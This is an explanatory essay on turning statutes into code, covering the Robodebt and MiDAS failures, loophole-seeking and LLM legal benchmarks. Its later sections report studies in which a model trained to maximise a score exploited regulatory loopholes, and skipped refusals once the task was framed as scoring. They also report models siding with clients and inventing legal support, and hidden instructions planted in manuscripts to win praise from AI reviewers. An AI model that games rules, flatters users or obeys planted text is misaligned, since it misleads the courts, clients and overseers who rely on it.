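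The first half of the argument is persuasive, although Gorissen has a commercial reason to make it. The results of Jurayj and colleagues give some idea of how many errors the simplest check, whether the program runs, would catch. When o3 wrote whole programs, 25 of the 100 did not produce the right amount. Ten failed to run, so a model could have seen that something was wrong and tried again. The other 15 ran but gave the wrong tax. For GPT-4.1, 30 programs failed to run and 31 gave the wrong tax.

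Comparing two attempts catches more errors. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve each case twice, once directly and once by encoding the facts for the hand-coded statutes, and accepted an answer only when the two results matched. The model then got 47 cases right and none wrong, and declined to answer the other 53. Two attempts can still agree on a wrong amount, as they did in six cases when GPT-5 encoded the facts twice.

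Tests could catch the remaining errors, but each test needs a correct answer. Experts supplied the answers for the SARA dataset. For a new statute, a lawyer has to work them out, so the tests depend on the same legal judgment they were meant to replace.

Gorissen partly accepts this. He writes that AI has made rules easy to draft, and that the bottleneck is now finding someone to check the result against the regulation. His solution is to make L4 look enough like legal text that lawyers and regulators can do this themselves. In his main example, a person is eligible for benefits if they are a citizen, have lived in the country for at least five years and have not been disqualified. A lawyer can read that code easily. But if the regulation requires only citizenship or five years' residence, not both, the code will still compile and run, and only a reader who compares it with the regulation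 will notice the error.

Merigoux and colleagues ran a small experiment on how well law students could check a statute's code against its text. They gave 18 French law students a short introduction to section 121 and part of its Catala code, in which they had deliberately changed an "at most" to an "at least". After 10 minutes of reading and 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging for people with no programming experience, but it is also a warning, since the other five had missed a mistake that reversed the rule. The students had little time and didn't know US tax law, so specialists would probably do better.

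### What an encoded statute can check

Sergot and colleagues compare a statute's encoded rules to the axioms from which mathematicians derive theorems. A computer can prove that Peter's citizenship follows from the encoded rules, but, they write, "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". The Catala team has a computer-checked proof that a key step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves the program's meaning. The proof begins with the Catala program, so it can't cover the step from the statute to Catala.

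A slightly shorter encoding of Ana's law shows how an error can slip through. It drops "blocked" and attaches section 3 directly to the payment:

```
if tenant and income < 2000, payment = 300                  (section 1)
   exception: if the person lives with a close relative,
              payment = 0                                   (section 3)
      exception to that: if the relative is over 70,
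              payment = 300                                 (section 3, "unless")
```

This version looks closer to the statute than the first, and it gives the right result in the first three rows of the table. But an exception whose condition is met replaces the rule above it without checking that rule's condition. A tenant who earns 5,000 a month and lives with a 72-year-old uncle would receive 300. The program still runs without errors, gives the same answer every time and can list every rule it applied.

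A programmer could catch this with one more test, in which a tenant with an income of 5,000 should receive nothing. The expected answer comes from someone who knows from section 1 that the income limit applies to everyone. Ana is under the limit, so if her uncle were 68, the right result would depend on whether an uncle is a close relative. Nobody could write a test for that case until an official or a court had decided that question.

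## What coding a statute adds, drops or gets wrong

Ana's housing law pays tenants with "a monthly income under 2,000". Like the statute, the simplified program for her claim left out the period over which to count the money. Ana earns the same every month, so the omission doesn't affect her, but it matters a great deal to tenants with seasonal work:

| Tenant | Monthly pay | Average over the year | Total payments if each month counts separately | Total payments if the average counts |
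|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4,200 for six months, then nothing | 2,100 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Cara | 3,000 for six months, then 600 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

A programmer who connects the program to payroll records has to choose one of these readings, or another such as the last three months. Whichever the programmer picks, the program will apply a rule that Parliament never passed, while citing section 1 as the source.

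### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti measured how much programmers add to a law in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They chose speed limits, which seem to be among the most mechanical laws. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks. They received speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a file of the speed limits. Each of the 52 worked alone on a program to count the violations during an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets.

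The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which three groups of programmers wrote code to enforce a speed limit. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

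Suppose a car travels at 58 miles an hour in a 55 zone for ten minutes, and a sensor records its speed once a second. One programmer counts every reading as an offence and issues 600 tickets. Another treats continuous speeding as a single offence and issues one ticket, or two if the car slows to 55 for a second halfway through. A third allows five miles an hour over the limit, as many police officers do, and issues none. All three agree on the limit and the car's speed. Traffic law rarely had to settle how to count readings, because an officer with a speed gun usually takes only one or two.

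The different instructions explain part of the spread, since anyone coding the intent of the law had good reason to ignore minor speeding. The students also had no legal training. But even someone who follows the letter of the law has to decide how to count readings.

Strict enforcement would also have penalised careful drivers, because on hilly roads the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The researchers warned governments against leaving such choices to outside contractors, since someone with rule-making authority should make them.

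### Three versions of the same copyright law

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether people with legal training agree more when they code statutes. Their three research assistants were legally trained and had already worked together on coding Australian statutes. In the first week, each separately encoded four exceptions to copyright, including one for research or study. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

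For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of terms or rules that the two shared by the average number that each had written. They then tidied the code, for example by removing words such as "the" and putting verbs in the present tense, and compared it again. These are the average similarities:

| | Terms, as written | Terms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
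| Week 1 | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Week 2 | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |

The rise from 4% to 58% is in the similarity of the terms, though the paper's introduction describes it as a rise in the similarity of the rules. Even after the meeting, almost none of the three coders' rules were identical until the researchers tidied the code.

Some differences between coders' versions have no legal significance. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two with the same results. Other differences may matter, as when one coder treated "research or study" as a single term and another split it into eight terms, including one for work by a person lecturing in a course of study. An Australian court has considered "research" and "study" separately, so the single term may depart from the law as courts apply it.

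The coders also dropped parts of the statute. One section lists five matters that "shall" be considered in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, but the third wrote them as plain facts, which drops the obligation. Two of the three versions that Witt and colleagues print also omit one of the five matters, how much of the work the person copied, though those coders may have covered it in another rule.

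The study involved only three people and used different sections each week, so it can't establish how much the meeting helped. It also compared the wording of the code without running all three versions on the same set of cases. Two rules can look different and always give the same answer, or differ by one character and often give different answers, so a similarity of 39% doesn't show how often the three programs would have reached different results.

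Researchers also have no official encoding to check their own against. Witt and colleagues explain that only the courts can conclusively interpret an Australian statute, and the constitution prevents them from giving advice before there is a real dispute. An encoder therefore can't ask a judge whether a draft is right. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which uses language models to do the encoding, faces the same obstacle and concludes that a true gold standard is impossible in some jurisdictions.

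### Fifteen bankruptcy tools

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) checked whether different programs gave the right results. They used a provision of the US Bankruptcy Code listing debts that survive bankruptcy. These include debts from fraud, child support and alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a web tool to ask users about their situation and tell them whether the provision applied. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

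"Undue hardship" is open-textured, and American courts use two competing tests for it. But the relationship between the three kinds of debt is settled. Courts consider each debt separately, so a tool has to ask about all three kinds and give advice on each.

Only two of the fifteen tools did this correctly, though one computer scientist had remarked at the start, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple." Some computer scientists thought the provision let people escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan, and built that into their tools. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans would never have learned that they might qualify for relief.

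The usual advice for preventing such mistakes is to add a lawyer to the team. One of the six mixed teams built a correct tool, compared with one of the nine teams without a law student, a difference too small to mean anything. The law students generally understood the provision, but they gave the computer scientists an outline or flowchart to code that left out details such as what should happen after a user answered "yes". In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. Members of the mixed team that succeeded explained the law and the code to each other throughout the session.

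The participants were students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies that have refined their products for decades. The experiment still counts against the common assumption that a clear provision can be coded safely, because thirteen teams made mistakes on the part of the provision that lawyers agree about.

Real systems also contain rules that nobody enacted. Escher and colleagues cite Colorado's benefits software, which asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in neither the law nor the official guidance.

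### Robodebt

Australia's government faced the question raised by Ana's "monthly income", but its law did specify a period. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, in a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in earlier years. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. The government treated the difference as a debt, as ANU Reporter explains.

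This calculation works only for someone with a steady wage. Suppose a casual worker earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income is 26,000, or 1,000 a fortnight on average. The software would count 1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would receive a demand for money she didn't owe.

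A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that an annual figure can't establish what someone earned in any particular fortnight. The lawyer also objected that recipients had to prove they owed nothing, often for periods several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019.

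The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. According to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, the government reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. It settled a first class action for more than A$1.8 billion, mostly in cancelled debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation.

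The history of Robodebt makes it hard to accept Witt and colleagues' description of the scheme as a case of legal errors "inadvertently encoded" in software. The department responsible for welfare payments developed the proposal, and a minister put it forward as a budget measure. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that this use of averaging didn't fit the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was inaccurate and broke the rules for calculating income. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as SBS News reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) records that she also referred six people to it for possible investigation.

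Robodebt's software did the calculation that officials wanted, so better programming would not have helped, and the software would have passed tests based on their instructions. Its averaging was an unlawful policy that officials could have applied with pocket calculators, but software made it cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. The income cap that OpenFisca's simulator wrongly applied to some overseas families was a different kind of error, because nobody had decided to deny them money.

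### Michigan's fraud detector

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. According to claimants who later sued, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month period, much as Robodebt did across a year. Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only by intentionally giving false information or hiding relevant information.

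When the records didn't match, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. Claimants then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value. The state took money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

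The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. Reviews of other cases brought the number of people wrongly accused to about 40,000. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

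MiDAS had both kinds of fault. Mismatched records could result from crude averaging or a mistake, and better programming might have removed many of these false alarms. But comparing records cannot establish that a person meant to deceive anyone. The agency chose to treat an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent and to let the system decide without an official looking at the file. Even without programming errors, a system designed this way would have accused people who never saw the questionnaire.

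### The rule-of-law objection

Some legal scholars object to turning law into code even when the code is accurate. Laurence Diver, a member of the COHUBICOL research project, makes this argument in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. People have to interpret a rule written in ordinary language before it takes effect in a particular situation, and anyone affected can argue for a different reading. Self-executing code takes effect without this interpretation. Diver thinks the flexibility of ordinary language is one of the ways law protects people, not a defect for engineers to fix.

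Much depends on how a government uses the code. Diver describes uses that range from adding searchable labels to legal documents, to testing draft policies and running public services, to a legislature enacting code that enforces itself. He thinks the uses at the start of this range can strengthen legal protection. He worries most about the last, which he says few supporters of rules as code want.

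But even a modest tool can influence how people understand the law. If the housing office puts Ana's law on a website, the form might ask, "Do you live with a close relative?" A tenant who lives with her uncle ticks yes and is refused. She may never find out that the law doesn't define "close relative" and that she could have argued an uncle isn't one.

Code can also become outdated while the statute's text stays the same. If a court decides that uncles are not close relatives, officials and lawyers who follow the courts will apply the new reading, but the program will keep refusing tenants until someone updates it. Legislative changes, at least to rates and thresholds, are easier to manage because platforms such as OpenFisca already date each value. A court ruling may change what a word covers, which is harder to express as a new value in a file.

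Robodebt supports this objection only in part. Recipients could still challenge their debts, and some won because the Act's text supported their case. But each ruling applied to one person, and the software kept producing new debts. The government could have changed the software after the first few rulings but chose not to.

Human officials don't always interpret the law afresh either. Many follow internal manuals, which can also be wrong or out of date. But unlike a program, an official can refer an odd case to a supervisor even if nobody anticipated it. Still, many people with legal problems can't get any help, and an imperfect calculator may be better for them than nothing if it only advises them and doesn't take away their money.

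### Replies to the objection

Publishing the code is the simplest remedy. Shay and her co-authors recommended it, along with a body to set standards for automated enforcement. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, as Merigoux and colleagues did when they read the French simulator's source code. It helps less if readers can't spot the errors, and most of the law students who certified the faulty Catala program had missed an error. Harry Surden, who moderated the session on the speeding study, suggested that appealing an automated decision should be as easy as making it.

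A more ambitious idea is to draft the text and the code together, so that problems in one lead to changes in the other. If Parliament had done this with Ana's law, the programmer would have asked what "monthly income" meant and the drafter could have written "income in the calendar month before the claim". This would work well for oversights, but less well where legislators left a word open on purpose. Witt and colleagues warn that programmers' needs may push drafters towards strict categories, and they doubt this is always fair to the people affected.

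Others would code only the provisions with clear answers. Witt and colleagues think prescriptive, self-contained rules are the best candidates. This advice is sensible, but the speed limit and bankruptcy experiments suggest it is riskier than it sounds. Someone has to notice that a provision is unclear, and "55 miles an hour" seemed clear until a sensor took continuous readings.

According to Diver, the legislative drafter Matthew Waddington wants code that people can trace back to the legislation and that adds no assumptions about how officials will carry it out. Waddington sees such code as an aid to people, not a way to decide cases automatically. A program for Ana's law could follow this advice by asking, "What is your monthly income?" and leaving the user to decide what that means. That is faithful to the statute, but Ben would still have to work out whether to enter this month's pay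 or his yearly average.

### Which version is the law

Governments that have experimented with rules as code have generally kept the written text as the law. In 2020 New South Wales published a coded version of its rules on raffles and other community gaming alongside the regulation, which remained the legal instrument. Since 2018 Denmark has required its ministries to consider whether new laws can be administered digitally. It asks for simple rules and objective criteria in the text, and parliament still passes the law as text.

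Under Australia's constitution, the courts have the final word on what a statute means, so Witt and colleagues regard an encoded version as one person's interpretation of it. But some Australian statutes give legal force to a computer's decisions. The Migration Act treats certain decisions by approved programs as the minister's own, but allows the minister to substitute a more favourable decision if the program wasn't working correctly.

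France has concentrated on whether officials understand the code. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may base an individual decision entirely on an algorithm only if it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked. It also barred agencies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without human control.

Code with no legal authority can still have a great deal of practical authority. At the conference on the speeding study, Surden pointed out that tax software such as TurboTax contains many legal judgments, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. Few taxpayers compare the program's answer with the statute. Similarly, if the housing office refused Ben because his yearly average was 2,100, he could appeal on the ground that the text doesn't mention an average, but he would first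 have to discover that the program had used one.

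## Reading the law to get around it: loopholes and opposing lawyers

Ben's pay is uneven because his work is seasonal, but another tenant could make his pay uneven on purpose to collect the 300. Few other kinds of text have readers with such a motive. People who misread recipes or news reports rarely stand to gain from it, and they don't hire professionals to argue for their reading. Hostile interpretation means reading a legal text for the meaning that serves one party, even if that goes against the text's evident purpose. In a dispute, the other party's lawyer does the same for their own client.

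### The bad man and the fixed threshold

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, described this kind of reader in an 1897 speech, *The Path of the Law*. He said that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as "a bad man" would, someone who ignores conscience and wants to predict what will happen to him. Holmes wanted lawyers to keep law and morality apart, because legal language is full of moral words that blur the two. He was not recommending bad behaviour. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions. Drafters still have to plan for the bad man, even if he is rare.

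Software could make such readers more common. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that someone will give an AI the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Some of the resulting tricks might be too complicated for people to notice, and penalties would not deter those.

The bad man can get around a rule, such as the 2,000 income limit in Ana's housing law, more easily than a standard, such as a payment for "tenants in need". Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. Like a speed limit, the income limit fits some cases badly. It lets in a tenant who earns 1,900 and has large savings, and shuts out one who earns 2,000 and has four children. It also lets a well-advised tenant work out exactly how much they can earn and still qualify.

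Dan earns 2,100 a month and gets nothing. He asks his employer to pay him 1,999 a month and the rest as a bonus in December:

| | Monthly pay | December bonus | Pay over the year | Housing payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,100 | 0 | 25,200 | 0 |
| After | 1,999 | 1,212 | 25,200 | 3,300 |

If each month counts separately, Dan now qualifies in every month except December. Parliament could stop this by counting average income over the calendar year, as the payroll program did for Ben. Dan would then ask for the bonus in January instead. If he took two bonuses in one year and none in the next, he would qualify every second year.

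### The odds of a gap

Suppose a law has 100 provisions, and each has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable gap, independently of the rest. Each provision is sound with probability 0.99, so all 100 are sound with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A drafter with a 99% chance of getting each provision right would still leave at least one gap in a 100-provision law nearly two times out of three, and an adviser looking for a way around the law needs to find only one.

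The 1% figure is only illustrative, and at 0.1% per provision the result falls to about 10%. Real mistakes also aren't independent. If they cluster in a few badly drafted laws, more laws will have none. But provisions that are harmless alone can leave a gap when combined, and 100 provisions make 4,950 pairs.

### Looking past the wording

Courts and legislatures have responded with doctrines that let a judge look past the wording. The best known in American tax law is the economic substance doctrine, which *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* by Preng, Webber and Vasquez traces to the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory had set up a company that lasted a few days and did no business, so that a transfer of shares would count as a corporate reorganisation and be taxed less. Her paperwork matched the statutory definition, but the Court ruled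 against her because this was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had in mind.

Courts then disagreed for decades about the test. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, which predates the current statute, describes three versions: some courts required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, some accepted either one, and others treated them as factors to weigh. In 2010 Congress chose the first version. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction now has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax.

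A program could apply that test only after someone had decided what counts as "meaningful" or "substantial" and whether the doctrine is "relevant".

Courts are still arguing about the meaning of "relevant". In 2018 the telecommunications company Liberty Global carried out a plan called Project Soy, which exploited a gap between the effective dates of two parts of the 2017 tax law, according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 against the company. National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) reports that the company lost a $2.4 billion deduction and faced a 40% penalty.

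The company asked the full court to rehear the case, warning of broad confusion among taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026). Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large companies, also found no meaningful guidance in the ruling. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* objects that many "perfectly innocent economic decisions are tax-motivated in some way". These critics represent or campaign for taxpayers, but their point is fair, because people choose pensions and mortgages partly for the tax relief, and a doctrine that depends on the taxpayer's purpose can't give them a clear line in advance. The Senate document is meant to protect some ordinary choices, such as whether to fund a business with debt or shares, and it acknowledges that doctrines of this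 kind can seem "at odds with an objective, 'rule-based' system".

Other countries have general anti-avoidance rules. Canada has had one since 1988. Britain's, from 2013, applies to tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

Ana's law could have one too. Suppose Parliament tells officials to ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to obtain the payment. Dan's bonus then no longer helps him. But Eva works for a firm that has always paid her 1,999 a month and a December bonus of 1,212. Her payslips are identical to Dan's, yet she is still entitled to her 3,300. A program that reads only payslips can't tell the two apart, so an official has to ask both of them why they are paid that way.

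### Models that look for loopholes

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) built a test called Shelter Check from 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. A tax lawyer needed at least nine hours to reconstruct each strategy, because official descriptions leave out the details. In 21 of the 36, the saving came from clever use of the legal text rather than from delaying tax or moving income to someone who pays less.

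The researchers gave models the legal texts, the facts and the steps of each strategy, and asked whether it was at least viable. A viable strategy has a reasonable legal basis, which may be enough to avoid penalties, even if it would lose in court. They then swapped in a step that made the strategy fail and asked again:

| Model | Working strategies called viable | Sabotaged strategies called viable |
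|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

A tax lawyer would have rejected every sabotaged strategy. The models tended to agree with whatever plan they were shown, sometimes by assuming helpful facts they hadn't been given.

Inventing a strategy was harder. Given only the law, the facts and the goal, o1-preview produced a workable plan for 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7. One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new, since the researchers found no sign of it when they searched court decisions and tax documents. These models date from 2024, so current ones would probably score much higher. The researchers published only five of the strategies and gave the full set to the tax authority.

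Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, looked for a different kind of flaw, one that disrupts a government as soon as someone notices it. Their model case is Australia in 2017, when several members of parliament turned out to hold a second citizenship without knowing it. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

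For the test, lawyers altered real legislation so that it still read normally but no longer worked. In one case they narrowed some definitions, and conduct that the act should have prohibited became legal. Six models had to find the flaw and explain why it mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10%, and the others scored between 2% and 7%. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 points, so the ranking means little. Models got no credit for finding a genuine problem other than the planted one. Sadler and Sherburn expect lawyers to do much better, but no lawyers took the test.

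Both tests asked models to look for flaws, but *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked. The researchers simulated 32 real sets of rules, in areas such as finance and medicine, without the amendments that authorities later passed to close loopholes. They then trained Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, by trial and error to score as high as it could under the rules. Whenever it exploited a gap, they added a rule against that trick and continued.

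The trained model found strategies matching 61% of the deleted amendments. Most of that ability was there before the training, since the same model matched 54% without it when the researchers sampled many answers. It may have read about these loopholes, which were public knowledge. In 20 fictional settings with planted loopholes, the untrained model did better than the trained one, 61% to 52%. The percentages are approximate because another model simulated the consequences of each strategy and judged the matches, although people who checked 100 of those matches agreed with 93.

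The wording of the request also mattered. Models often refused when the researchers asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to maximise a score. A client who wanted help with a profitable scheme would therefore not need to mention avoidance.

### The same case, twenty times

Hostile readers also appear in court, where each side needs the judge to accept its reading. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models decide such disputes consistently. They took 500 federal appeals that three-judge panels had decided two to one, and had o1 change the names and condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side. They then gave every case to three models 20 times each, with the same wording and with randomness set as low as possible.

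| Model | Cases in which it named both winners | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The model's agreement with the court was close to chance, which is not surprising for cases chosen because judges disagreed. A legal expert who read pairs of the model's contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight they gave to the competing interests.

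A litigant could exploit the variation in a model's answers by asking repeatedly and showing the judge only the best result. If a model favours her side in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. She could also reword the question, which changed models' answers in the ordinary-meaning tests, to get more answers to choose from. Her opponent could do the same. A court using a model could run the question a fixed number of times and publish the split, since reporting 14 answers to 6 is more honest than reporting either answer alone.

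Clearer questions and newer models give steadier results. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had decided which state's law governed a car accident. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. Some judges had to apply a rule, the law of the place of the accident. Others had to apply a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 read both sides' arguments and reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

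The judges applied the cap less often than the law required, by 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them thought the cap unjust and that the standard gave them more room to avoid it. They also doubt that following the parties' home state is the only proper reading of the standard, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate discretion. Holmes's bad man would probably prefer GPT-5 because he could predict its decisions. The experiment didn't include an avoidance scheme, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have looked beyond the paperwork to the substance of one.

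### Taking the side of whoever asks

A model can also favour the person using it. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models in the role of a lawyer who interviews a client over several turns, and compares their advice with the court record. Models tended to accept the client's version of events and use their legal knowledge to support it, and some invented support. If two neighbours each describe their dispute to the same chatbot, both may get a confident opinion in their favour, which either could present to the other, or to a court, as neutral.

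Misleading legal sources can also sway AI models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were worse at resisting such sources than smaller ones. On one measure of resistance, GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, scored 13.4%, while a Qwen model with 8 billion scored 20.3%. Some models resisted better when asked to pick out the incorrect answer, which suggests that part of the problem is a habit of agreeing with the material they are given.

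A model judge that hears both sides can still be swayed by the more persuasive advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models write arguments for both sides of 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, then decided each case after reading opposing arguments from two different advocates. Because advocates took sides at random, each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. In the most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 66% and 79% of the time before judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's larger models, and about 90% before one DeepSeek model.

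Human judges also respond to good advocacy, and they should, so 50% isn't the right figure. A judge that picked winners at random would also score 50%. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same arguments, so nobody knows whether the models are easier to sway than people. But if a court announced which model it used, a party could try hundreds of versions of its brief on that model and file the most successful one, which it can't do with a human judge.

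*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that the opposing party also supplies much of what a legal model reads, including contracts, briefs and evidence. In July 2025, 18 research manuscripts turned out to contain hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. A party could hide similar text in a brief, although the lawyer who signs it would be accountable for it.

### Searching a bill before it becomes law

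Governments can run the same searches first. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) says Shelter Check was originally meant to find avoidance strategies before accountants and lawyers do. Liu and colleagues propose testing rules this way before they take effect, with experts checking every suspected loophole. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles instead encode tax rules by hand and let software agents search for profitable sequences of actions. This avoids a language model's errors but requires someone to do the encoding.

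Checking the results would take most of the effort. Suppose a tax agency uses a model to screen 1,000 candidate schemes, of which 30 work. At o3's rates in the Shelter Check test, it would flag 29 of the 30, along with about 323 of the 970 that don't work. Only about one in 12 flagged schemes would work, and the agency would need tax lawyers, many of whom charge more than $1,000 an hour, to identify them. The sabotaged strategies in the test were near misses, so a model might reject ordinary bad ideas more easily. Even so, the agency would have to check every flagged scheme, while an avoider can stop at the first one that works.

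A list of flaws can also mislead drafters. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, most often vague phrases such as "exceptional circumstances". Some of these may be mistakes, but vague wording also stops people like Dan from planning around a threshold. A drafter who replaced every vague phrase with a number would give them more thresholds to plan around.

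Closing loopholes one at a time didn't stop the model from finding new strategies in Liu and colleagues' simulations either, even in the five they continued for 100 rounds. Later strategies often complied with the wording of the added rules but relied on the same trick, because many of the fixes had targeted the wording rather than the trick. A drafter in that position can keep adding rules, or can add a purpose test and accept that officials will have to question Eva about her bonus.

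## Where models succeed and fail on legal tests

In some legal benchmarks, the model reads a sentence and picks a label from a short list, while in others it gets an instruction and a folder of documents and has to write a finished report. The best models now get most of the short questions right, but they seldom finish a long assignment without a mistake.

### Choosing from fixed answers

LegalBench's 162 tasks come from 36 sources, and Hazy Research's *Task organization* sorts them into six kinds of reasoning:

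- Issue-spotting: deciding whether some facts raise a particular legal question, such as whether a forum post is about housing law.
- Rule-recall: stating the correct rule in a jurisdiction, such as the hearsay rule in US federal courts.
- Rule-conclusion: giving the legal outcome of some facts.
- Rule-application: explaining the reasoning that leads to the outcome.
- Interpretation: working out what a legal text, such as a contract clause, provides.
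- Rhetorical analysis: working out what part a passage plays in a legal argument.

In one of the easiest tasks, the model reads a sentence from a court opinion and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. The wording often reveals the answer, because judges who overrule a case tend to use the word "overrule". In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind on which even programs that only count how often each word appears are almost perfect. The legal AI company Paxton AI advertised an accuracy above 94% on this test.

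In a much harder task, the model reads a question that a judge asked a lawyer at a hearing and picks the judge's purpose from seven options, including clarification, criticism and humour. If a judge asks, "So under your rule the police could search any car?", she may want to clarify the rule, explore its consequences or show that it is absurd, so two experienced lawyers could easily choose different labels.

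The testing company Vals AI updated its ranking of 149 models on *LegalBench* on October 1, 2026. Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, just ahead of the newer Fable 5.1. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 86.02%, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, scored 86.04%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 84.32%.
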